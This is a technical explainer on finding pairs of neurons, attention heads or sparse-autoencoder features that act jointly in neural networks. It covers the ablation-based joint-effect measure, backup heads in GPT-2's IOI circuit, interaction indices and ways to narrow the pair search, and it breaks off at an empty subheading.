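# Finding pairs of neurons or features that act jointly in a neural network, using the network's structure to narrow the search

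## What it means for two parts of a network to act jointly, and why every pair cannot be tested

Two parts of a neural network act jointly when the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Such pairs matter in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. One part may be a backup for another, so that removing either alone changes little, or each may be useless without the other. Testing parts one at a time misses backups and gives a misleading picture of parts that depend on each other. Testing pairs reveals both relations, but even a small language model has hundreds of millions of pairs, so researchers have to choose which to test.

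### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, whose values come from training. Its smallest part is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. The activation of a larger part of the network is the list of numbers, or vector, that the part outputs.

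Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a residual stream, the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work independently, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and processes each token separately.

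Neurons are often poor units of explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions in a network's activations that each tend to represent one recognisable thing. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers.

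Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can remove or alter on its own, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or a feature. Erramilli (2026) uses the word in the same broad sense in *Mechanistic Tomography*. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, its mean or its value on another input, then running the rest of the network as usual. The choice of replacement can change the result.

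### Two toy functions

Pick a number that measures how well the network does, for instance its margin in favour of the right answer. The single effect D_i is the drop in that number when component i alone is ablated, and D_ij is the drop when i and j are both ablated. The joint effect is what the single effects leave unexplained:

J_ij = D_ij − D_i − D_j

If the effects of the two components add up, J is zero. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applies the same formula to DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, under the name "epistasis". Geneticists use that word when the combined effect of several genes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

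Suppose two components have outputs x and y, each 1 when its component is intact and 0 when it is ablated. Then ReLU(x + y − 1) computes logical AND, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes logical OR. The sum x + y serves as a comparison.

| Function | Both intact | x ablated | y ablated | Both ablated | D_x | D_y | D_xy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
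| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the AND, ablating either input alone reduces the output to 0, so the drop from ablating both is smaller than the sum of the two single drops. In the OR, either input alone keeps the output at 1, so the output drops only when both are ablated.

A researcher who tests one input at a time would credit each input of the AND with the entire output, for a total credit of 2 on an output of 1. The single effects of the AND are also identical to those of the plain sum, so they don't show that x and y depend on each other. The problem is worse for the OR, where both inputs score zero, the same as a component with no connection to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They show that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and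 single effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no score built from those quantities can separate the two.

Automated search methods have the same problem. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the OR into a one-layer transformer with two heads and tested three search methods on it. Their own algorithm, ACDC, goes through the network's connections in turn and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. It deleted the first input of the OR because the second was enough to maintain the output, then kept the second because removing it would now change the output. A method that ranks heads by gradients found neither input. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested a toy AND as well as an OR. Standard search methods recovered both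 inputs of the AND but at most one of the OR, and with ACDC the search order determined which one was kept.

### Both patterns in a trained model

The standard test case is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which here means completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, contribute much of the output signal for "Mary". When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the model's margin for the right name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which is the OR pattern with eleven heads instead of two.

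The AND pattern appears in the same circuit. Four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and they depend on nine other heads that supply information about the repetition. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured all 36 pairs between the two groups and found a negative joint effect in every one. The effects ranged from −0.004 to −0.503, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. An effect of −0.004 is negligible even though it is statistically significant, so a search for joint pairs needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test.

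Backup heads also don't all behave as the toy OR predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with its value on another prompt. Under that ablation, three of the backup heads that most resemble name movers had a joint effect with the name-mover group of at most 0.02 in magnitude. Another backup head did behave as the OR predicts, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

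Chen and colleagues found that the AND-like connections on this task mostly came from heads with different functions, while the OR-like ones almost always came from heads with the same function. This fits the everyday reading of the two gates, in which AND joins parts that work only together and OR joins parts that can replace each other.

### Counting the pairs

A set of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling n doubles the number of single tests and roughly quadruples the number of pair tests. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, for a total of 36,864. For features, suppose a dictionary has 16,384 entries, 16 of which are active on a given prompt.

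To turn pairs into time, assume 1,000 prompts per pair and a computer that manages 10,000 forward passes a second, where a forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. Each pair then costs one extra pass per prompt, since the single effects need measuring only once. (For the whole dictionary they take about 27 minutes.)

| Components | Number | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 17 minutes |
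| MLP neurons, GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 679,458,816 | 2.2 years |
| Features in one dictionary | 16,384 | 134,209,536 | 155 days |
| Features active on one prompt | 16 | 120 | 0.012 seconds, on that prompt alone |

Testing every pair is possible in principle, and 155 such computers could finish the dictionary in a day. But one dictionary of this size for each of the 12 layers gives 19.3 billion pairs, which would take one computer about 61 years. GPT-2 small is also tiny by present standards, and a larger model would have more pairs, each of which would take longer to test. The heads of a small model form only 10,296 pairs. Testing them all takes little computing, so no shortcut is needed, and the complete results can be used to check shortcuts meant for larger searches.

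Testing only pairs is already a compromise, because larger groups can also act jointly. The same 144 heads form 487,344 triples and about 10^43 subsets of all sizes, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call exact methods over all combinations intractable for the models people care about. There is some reason to start with pairs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in two tasks that strong interactions among many elements usually come with strong interactions among fewer. When a group had one of the strongest interactions, on average more than 80% of its subsets with one fewer element were also among the strongest. Those elements were words and image patches in the input, though, so it is a guess that internal components follow the same pattern.

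### One input or all inputs

The last row of the table differs from the others because it counts only pairs of features that are active on one prompt. Replacing an inactive feature by zero changes nothing, so every pair that contains one has J = 0 on that prompt. This leaves the 120 pairs among the 16 active features, and a researcher can test them all. Skipping inactive features is safe within one layer. Across layers, ablating an earlier feature can activate a later feature that was inactive before, which is how a backup behaves. The results hold only for that prompt.

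Finding every pair that acts jointly on at least one input is much harder, partly because there are so many pairs and partly because two given features are rarely active together. With 16 of 16,384 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about one prompt in 1,000. If features fired independently, two given features would both be active on about one prompt in a million, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly contain no such prompt. Real features don't fire independently, and related ones coincide far more often than this, but most of the 155 days would still be spent measuring zeros. Searching over all inputs therefore requires choosing prompts as carefully as pairs.

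Butler and colleagues worked on both problems. In text, they looked for groups of words that interact within a particular passage. For the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, they measured accuracy over a set of multiple-choice history questions. A pair may determine one answer but have little effect on average accuracy, or have a modest average effect without determining any single answer.

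### From all pairs to a few

Some behaviours need no pair search. A check that takes little compute is to ablate several components at a time, in a few dozen or a few hundred different combinations, and see whether adding up single effects predicts the results. Erramilli recommends starting with the measurements that need the least compute, testing them on held-back interventions, and adding pairs only if a systematic error remains. In his own tests, a fitted sum of single effects explained 98% of the variance in how Qwen-2.5-7B's tendency to refuse requests responded to ablation, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, he did need a pair term. The need was clearer in the DNA model. For ten rows of its weights, suppressed to half strength, *Structure is not mechanism* reports that single effects explained 52% of the variance on held-back combinations,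 and that adding the 45 pair terms raised this to 89%.

When pairs do matter but there are too many to test, the search has three steps. First, the researcher scores every pair using a method that does not require running the network once per pair, and shortlists the highest-scoring pairs. The score may come from earlier ablations or from a structural prior, computed from the architecture or the weights, which limit which components can influence each other's effects. Second, the researcher ablates each pair on the shortlist and computes J directly. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 pairs take 17 minutes. Third, the researcher retests the pairs with a large J on fresh prompts and under changed conditions, because the largest of many noisy measurements are large partly by luck.

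Mistakes in the first step do the most harm, because a joint pair that the score ranks too low is never tested, and no later step can recover it. Including a useless pair wastes only one test, which reveals the mistake. The shortlist should therefore be judged by its recall, the share of all truly joint pairs that it contains. A random shortlist of 10,000 pairs from the dictionary would have an expected recall of 0.007%, and a useful score must do far better than that.

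## How the joint effect of a pair is measured

The joint effect of a pair compares four runs of the network on each prompt. Write Y for the output measure, with a first subscript that is 1 if i is intact and 0 if i is ablated, and a second subscript that does the same for j. Then D_i = Y11 − Y01, D_j = Y11 − Y10, D_ij = Y11 − Y00, and

J_ij = D_ij − D_i − D_j = −(Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00)

The expression in brackets is the second difference, the usual measure of interaction in statistics and game theory. J has the opposite sign because it measures damage instead of output. Both sign conventions are common, so readers should check which one each paper uses before comparing numbers across papers.

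The sign of J is easier to interpret when the formula is written as J_ij = (D_ij − D_i) − D_j. The term in brackets is the further damage from ablating j when i is already gone, so J is the amount by which ablating i changes the damage from ablating j. The same is true with i and j swapped. J is positive when one component can substitute for the other, as in the toy OR, and negative when both are needed, as in the toy AND. It is also negative when one feeds the other. For example, if i acts only through j, ablating i after j does no further damage, so D_ij = D_j and J = −D_i.

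This reading assumes that both components help. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads that push the model towards the wrong name on the IOI task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive J between each of them and each of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. Ablating one of the negative heads raised the model's margin by 1.25 in the intact network, but by only 0.62 when one of the S-inhibition heads was already ablated. The negative head's effect on the margin therefore went from −1.25 to −0.62, which gives J = +0.63. J is positive here because the negative head does less harm without the S-inhibition head, even though neither head is a backup for the other. J should therefore always appear beside the two single effects.

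J also depends on the scale of the output measure. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the right name leads its only rival by 4 logits, and each of two components contributes 2 of them. Ablating one component reduces the lead to 2 and ablating both reduces it to 0, so J = 0. The probability of the right name is 0.982 with neither component ablated, 0.881 with one ablated and 0.5 with both. Ablating one therefore lowers the probability by 0.101 and ablating both lowers it by 0.482, so J = 0.280. Measured in probabilities, the two components look like backups for each other, even though their effects on the logits add exactly.

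### A worked case

The Greater-Than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others, over 1,000 prompts. To ablate an MLP layer, they replaced its output with its mean over prompts in which the starting year ends in 01. Ablating MLP1 lowered the measure by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. So

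J = 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216

MLP2's effect is 0.517 when MLP1 is intact and 0.733 when MLP1 is ablated. The measurement was repeated for all six pairs among the first four MLP layers, then again with resampled ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on one matching 01 prompt instead of the mean.

| Pair | J, mean ablation | J, resampled ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
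| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

The paper that first mapped this circuit describes the early MLPs as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain would make every J negative. The three pairs with MLP0 fit this pattern, but MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1 and MLP3. Nobody had ablated these layers in combination before, so there is no independent result to check this against, but the two kinds of ablation agree on the sign of J for all six pairs.

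### Larger sets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove how pairs fit into the effect of ablating a larger set. The total is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For three components this is

D_ijk = D_i + D_j + D_k + J_ij + J_ik + J_jk + J_ijk

where J_ijk is whatever the single and pair terms leave over. For any set T, the interaction term is

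J_T = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where the sum runs over all subsets R of T, including the empty one, and Y(R) is the output with R ablated. For two components it reduces to J_ij. The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any network, output measure and type of ablation, and it does not promise that the higher terms are small. A set of ten components has 1,023 terms, of which 10 are single effects and 45 are pairs.

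The three-way term J_ijk also measures how much ablating a third component changes a pair's joint effect. If k is already ablated, the joint effect of i and j is J_ij + J_ijk. A pair's joint effect therefore depends on the background state, meaning which other components are intact during the test, unless the pair has no interactions with anything else.

### What changes the answer

The effect of the background can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's 144 heads into the 26 in the published IOI circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the 118 heads lowered the margin for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered the margin less (3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (4.75). The joint effect of the two groups was −2.52, larger in magnitude than the effect of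 ablating the 118 heads alone.

J also depends on the replacement value. Zero and the mean are simple choices, but they can put a component in a state that no real input produces. A resampled value is realistic, but its effect depends on the prompt it comes from. In the Greater-Than table, switching from the mean to resampled values lowered J for MLP2 and MLP3 by about a third, from 0.134 to 0.087.

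The choice of prompt for resampling can make an interaction nearly disappear. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a replacement prompt that swaps the two names with one that uses three different names and repeats none. With the swapped prompt, the interaction between each head and the rest of the model nearly vanished, along with most of the measured importance of the heads that help detect the repeated name. Those heads behave much the same on a swapped prompt because it still contains a repeated name. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far a head's output was moved from its original value, and the paper relates the interaction's size to how curved the later computation is over that range.

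A researcher can also run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore components to their original values. For one name mover, corrupting it in an intact run lowered the score by 0.294, but restoring it in a corrupted run raised the score by 2.575. For a head that helps to detect the repeated name, corruption lowered the score by 1.082, but restoration raised it by only 0.020. Restoring this head helps little while the rest of the model is still processing a prompt without a repeated name. Across all heads, the two ways of ranking importance had a correlation of 0.51 on this task in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

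Starting from a corrupted run also reverses the sign of the comparison for a pair. In the toy OR, restoring either input alone gains 1 and restoring both also gains 1, so the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In the toy AND, restoring either input alone gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, so the joint gain is larger than the sum. Restoration experiments therefore measure −J, with everything else left corrupted.

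### Averaging over backgrounds

Since J varies with the background, one option is to average it over many. Choose n components and, for each pair, let every other component be intact or ablated with equal probability. Game theorists call the average second difference the Banzhaf interaction index:

B_ij = −(average of J_ij over all 2^(n−2) backgrounds)

The better-known Shapley interaction index averages the same second differences with different weights. It gives equal total weight to each possible number of intact components outside the pair, whereas the Banzhaf index gives equal weight to each background. With 16 components, a pair has 14 others and so 16,384 backgrounds. In about 82% of these, between 5 and 9 of the others are intact, so the Banzhaf index mostly measures the pair's interaction when about half of the other components are ablated. The Shapley index gives those backgrounds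 a third of the total weight. The ordinary one-pair test leaves all 14 others intact, so its J is one of the 16,384 values that both indices average.

The Banzhaf index can be estimated without running all four conditions for each pair. Code each component as +1 if it is intact and −1 if it is ablated. Any function of the 16 states is then a sum of products of these codes, with one coefficient for each group of components. This is a Fourier expansion for on–off variables. The coefficient of a pair is the average of the output multiplied by the two codes, and Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that it equals a quarter of the averaged second difference:

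c_ij = B_ij / 4

Each run that ablates a random half of the components provides information about all 120 pairs at once. Search methods can use this when only a few coefficients are large.

### How much do pairs add?

Ma and colleagues used this framework to measure how far sparse autoencoder features depart from additivity. They studied three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, the IOI task and comparing numbers. This gave 18 settings. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They removed the contributions of different subsets of these features from the activation and left the rest of it unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

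Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. The researchers sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted their models to 256 of them and tested the predictions on the other 128. The simpler model had a constant and 16 single effects, and the pairwise model added 120 pair terms. Their main measure is the additivity residual

SAR_r = E[(g(S) − a_r(S))²] / Var[g(S)]

Here g(S) is the model's output when it retains subset S, and a_r is the best approximation of g that uses terms of at most r features. SAR_1 is the share of the variation in g across subsets that single-feature effects do not explain. In Fourier terms, it is the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups of two or more features, divided by the sum of all squared coefficients except the constant's.

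The median SAR_1 ranged from 0.015 (Mistral on the IOI task) to 0.082 (Llama on pronouns), so adding up single effects explained between 92% and 98% of the variation on a typical prompt. Adding pair terms still raised the average rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the 128 test subsets, from 0.9782 to 0.9959, with improvements in all 18 settings. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, the predictions were worse than the pairwise model's in every setting, so the gain did not come merely from having more terms. But the pairwise model needs enough data, and with 160 subsets to fit its 137 coefficients, it beat the single-effect model in only 9 of the 18 settings.

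The choice of features accounts for part of this near-additivity. The researchers replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 rotated mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total. The mixtures had a higher median SAR_1 in all 18 settings. For Mistral on verb agreement, the residual was 0.022 with the original features and 0.120 with the mixtures. For Mistral on comparing numbers, the difference was negligible (0.0646 against 0.0656). A good choice of components can therefore reduce the number of interactions that need explaining, though the size of the reduction depends on the task.

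SAR_1 also depends strongly on depth. The results above come from later layers of each model. At the earliest layers sampled, the median SAR_1 for copying, fact recall and the IOI task was between 0.11 and 0.28. It fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons. SAR_1 in rotated coordinates also fell in eight of nine, so part of the cause is that a late layer has less computation after it in which effects can combine.

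Ma and colleagues found much larger departures from additivity in steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions for 1,024 combinations of them. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing. Single effects alone left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding pair terms reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.59 to 0.78. Pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it in 4 of the 14 subjects, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

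It isn't clear which difference between the experiments matters most. The steering directions act at 16 layers rather than one, and they push activations away from their normal values. Accuracy also changes in steps of one whole question, so it departs from additivity even when the underlying logits are additive. The unexplained share also depended on the number of directions. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, it was 26% for 6 directions and 78% for 16.

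Single effects are therefore often enough to predict what happens when several features of a late layer are missing. Pairs matter more in early layers, when many changes act at different depths, and when the exact ordering of combinations is important. But a pair can act strongly even when the additivity residual is small. Suppose all 16 features have an average single effect of D and one pair has an average joint effect that is also D. Each single effect adds D²/4 to the variance and the pair adds D²/16, so the pair accounts for only about 1.5% of the total. A search for such pairs can therefore succeed even when the residual is close to zero.

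### When one number hides two relations

An average J near zero can mean that a pair doesn't interact, or that it interacts in opposite ways on different backgrounds. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. All three inputs start at 1, and ablating an input sets it to 0. For the first two inputs, J is −2 when the third is intact and +2 when the third is ablated, so the average over these two backgrounds is 0.

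*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same function with ablated inputs replaced by random bits. J for two of the inputs is then 0 if the third is also ablated, and +1/2 or −1/2 if it is intact. The Shapley interaction index averages these two cases, which gives a magnitude of 1/4. Another family of indices attributes the whole effect to the group of three and returns 0 for each pair. The paper describes this as a general failure of signed pair scores, but its theorem covers only one function, as noted in the paper. The information is lost when the values of J on many backgrounds are reduced to one number, and J on any one background is still well defined.

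Their remedy is to report two numbers for each pair. Synergy is the largest value of −J on any background, and redundancy is the largest value of J, with a minimum of zero for each. In the terms used here, synergy means that two components need each other and redundancy that one covers for the other. A pair can have both. Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the IOI circuit, using mean ablation and five sets of prompts. They ran all 1,024 combinations of the ten heads, which gives 256 backgrounds for each of the 45 pairs. These are the averages they report for some of the roles in the circuit:

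| Heads in the pair | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all supply information about the repeated name. When paired with S-inhibition heads, they show almost no redundancy on any background, so the sign of J hardly depends on the other heads. This agrees with Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who used resampled ablation and found negative joint effects between the same groups. Duplicate-token and induction heads, in contrast, are the clearest example of redundancy.

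Name movers and S-inhibition heads both show more synergy than redundancy. The paper's caption instead describes pairs within a role as mainly redundant, which one might expect of name movers because they do similar work. Both scores are maximums over 256 backgrounds, so one unusual or noisy background can determine them. They establish that both signs occur, but not how often. The share of backgrounds with each sign, together with the J of the intact network, would give a better picture.

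### Two meanings of redundancy

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) uses "redundancy" for the opposite sign of J. He studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He ablated eight triples of features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, and measured the effect on features at layer 17 in 200 cells. For each affected feature, he divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the single effects. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 measured effects of triples, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the single effects and 7 were larger. In an earlier study of 20 pairs, he found a median ratio of 0.74.

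Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant, has no synergy, and contains no logic gates that need several features at once. But less-than-additive damage is a negative J, which AND gates also produce. The toy AND, which needs both of its inputs, has a ratio of 1/2, and a three-way AND has a ratio of 1/3. Backups have a ratio above 1. Taken at face value, the study's ratios therefore show almost no backups and leave open whether the model contains AND gates.

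| Sign of J | Typical cause | Aghilar and colleagues | Kendiukhov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Both needed, or one feeds the other | Synergy | Redundancy |
| Positive | One covers for the other | Redundancy | Synergy |

The low ratios could also arise because the features in a triple form a chain. They come from different layers and mostly have related biological labels, so an earlier feature may act partly through a later one. Their separate effects would then overlap, because ablating either one removes some of the same signal. This overlap could reasonably be called redundancy in the everyday sense, but it doesn't imply that the model could do without either feature.

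The ratio also falls below 1 whenever additive effects have opposite signs, because it uses absolute values. If one feature raises a target by 2 and another lowers it by 1, their joint effect is 1 and the ratio is 1/3, although J = 0. Kendiukhov also measured effects as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, but his description of the method does not make clear which standard deviation he used. If he used the standard deviation of the change across cells, independent and perfectly additive effects of equal size would give a ratio of 1/√2 = 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for triples. The reported values are 0.74 and 0.59, so the apparent increase in redundancy from pairs to triples could be an artifact of the measure. Recomputing J for each target from the raw, signed changes in activation would show whether it is.

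## Searching by experiment alone: single effects, conditional ablation and group ablation

A researcher can use ablation results to choose which pairs to test next, even without knowing how the components are connected. They can test only components with large single effects, or keep a known component ablated and test each of the others again. They can also ablate random groups and solve for the few interactions that explain the results. A structural prior is worth using only if it finds joint pairs that these searches miss or finds the same pairs in fewer runs.

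### Starting from large single effects

Statisticians often assume that two variables rarely interact unless they also matter individually, an assumption called heredity or hierarchy. *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) builds it into a regression method. Strong heredity allows a pair to have an interaction term only if both variables have effects of their own, while weak heredity requires this of only one.

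To apply this to ablation, a researcher measures all n single effects and keeps the k largest. Strong heredity leaves the k(k − 1)/2 pairs among the kept components. Weak heredity adds the k(n − k) pairs that join a kept component to a discarded one. Suppose the researcher keeps the top 1% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, which is 369 of 36,864. At the speed assumed earlier (1,000 prompts per pair and 10,000 forward passes a second), the pair tests take this long:

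| Pairs tested | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 679,458,816 | 2.2 years |
| At least one kept neuron (weak heredity) | 13,534,551 | 16 days |
| Two kept neurons (strong heredity) | 67,896 | 1.9 hours |

Measuring the single effects takes another hour. The saving is large, but the toy OR fails both versions of the test because ablating either input alone has no effect.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit come close to this. Gong and colleagues set aside the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by the size of their single effects, using zero ablation. None of the eight known backups was in the top 20. They score the whole ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Ranking by single effects scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation,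 so the choice of replacement value partly determines how many backups such a screen misses. Even the name movers look unimportant when judged by their single effects, which add up to only 0.30, although together they contribute 2.52 directly to the model's margin for the right name.

Heredity fails here because the single effects are measured only in the intact network. The single effect of x in the toy OR, averaged over both states of y, is 1/2, the same as in the toy AND. Heredity therefore holds for the OR if single effects are averaged over many backgrounds. It still fails for a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, because the effect of x is +1 or −1 depending on y and averages to zero.

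### Corrupting and restoring

Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run gives a second set of single effects. For the toy functions, the two sets compare as follows:

| Function | Loss from corrupting one input of an intact run | Gain from restoring one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

The two columns together distinguish all three functions, and they take about 2n runs instead of n²/2.

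Chen and colleagues used this in circuit discovery, the search for the connections between components that matter for a task. Most discovery methods only corrupt connections, so they miss inputs of an OR. Chen and colleagues ran each method both by corrupting connections and by restoring them, then compared the two circuits. They labelled a connection AND if only corruption found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did.

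They checked the labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small and measuring how much the output distribution changed. As expected, removing two AND connections changed it about as much as removing one, removing a single OR connection changed it little, and removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one.

They also built combined circuits on three tasks with three discovery methods: ACDC, a gradient method called EAP, and EdgePruning, which learns what connections to keep. At every size from 100 to 5,000 connections, deleting the combined circuit from the model hurt performance more than deleting a corruption-only circuit. This makes sense if the corruption-only circuit leaves backups in place. The gap was largest for EAP, which finds neither input of an OR. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds.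 For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, using both directions reduced the average difference between two EdgePruning runs by about 90 connections. But when run alone, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the corruption-only ones, since one input of each OR is enough for that.

The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections are mislabelled as AND or OR. As a working assumption, Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections.

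Corrupting and restoring components one at a time can also miss an OR that feeds an AND. Suppose the output is 1 only when z is intact and at least one of x and y is intact. Corrupting x alone changes nothing because y is still intact, and restoring x alone changes nothing because z is still corrupted. The analysis by Chen and colleagues avoids this case by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output, but in real circuits gates feed other gates through many layers.

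### Ablating a known component and rescanning the rest

If a researcher already knows one member of a pair, finding its partners takes one extra scan. With component i ablated, the researcher measures the effect of every other component again. The change in the effect of component j is J_ij, so n − 1 new runs per prompt give the joint effect of i with each other component. For the dictionary of 16,384 features, one such scan takes 27 minutes at the assumed speed. Scanning once for every feature, without repeating pairs, takes the full 155 days.

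The researcher can also ablate a whole set S before rescanning. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect is then the sum of all its interactions with members of S, including those that involve several members at once. For a candidate u and a set of two components a and b, this sum is

J_ua + J_ub + J_uab

One scan measures only the sum of the terms, so it doesn't show which members of S are responsible. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel.

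Scanning after ablating a set of components can find redundancy that no pair test on the intact network would detect. If three components can each produce the behavior alone, ablating any two of them changes nothing, so every pair has J = 0. A scan run with two of them already ablated finds the third, because ablating it now has an effect.

Gong and colleagues call their version conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. It measures how much each candidate's ablation changes the model's logits, first with S intact and then with S ablated. The size of the change on one prompt is

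E = Σ p_t (v_t − v̄)²

where v_t is the change in the logit of token t, p_t is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average of v_t weighted by those probabilities. The score is the average E with S ablated minus the average E with S intact. A backup should score high because its effect grows. The method needs no labelled right answers, though it does need the researcher to supply S.

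With the three name movers as S, CoAx ranked the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941. Ranking heads by their effect after the ablation, without subtracting the earlier effect, gave 0.758, because heads that matter with or without the ablation also scored high. CoAx used 283 runs per prompt, not counting the intact run. Testing each candidate separately against each name mover took 567 runs and reached 0.927, so for this circuit most of the useful information is in the pair effects. On one GPU with 48 prompts, a scan took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

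The damage to the margin shows why a conditional scan is needed:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group is close to additive on its own, so neither looks unusual. The joint effect of the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is larger than the effect of ablating either group alone. Gong and colleagues describe a random set of the same size as approximately additive, but give no figures.

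#### How much the starting set matters

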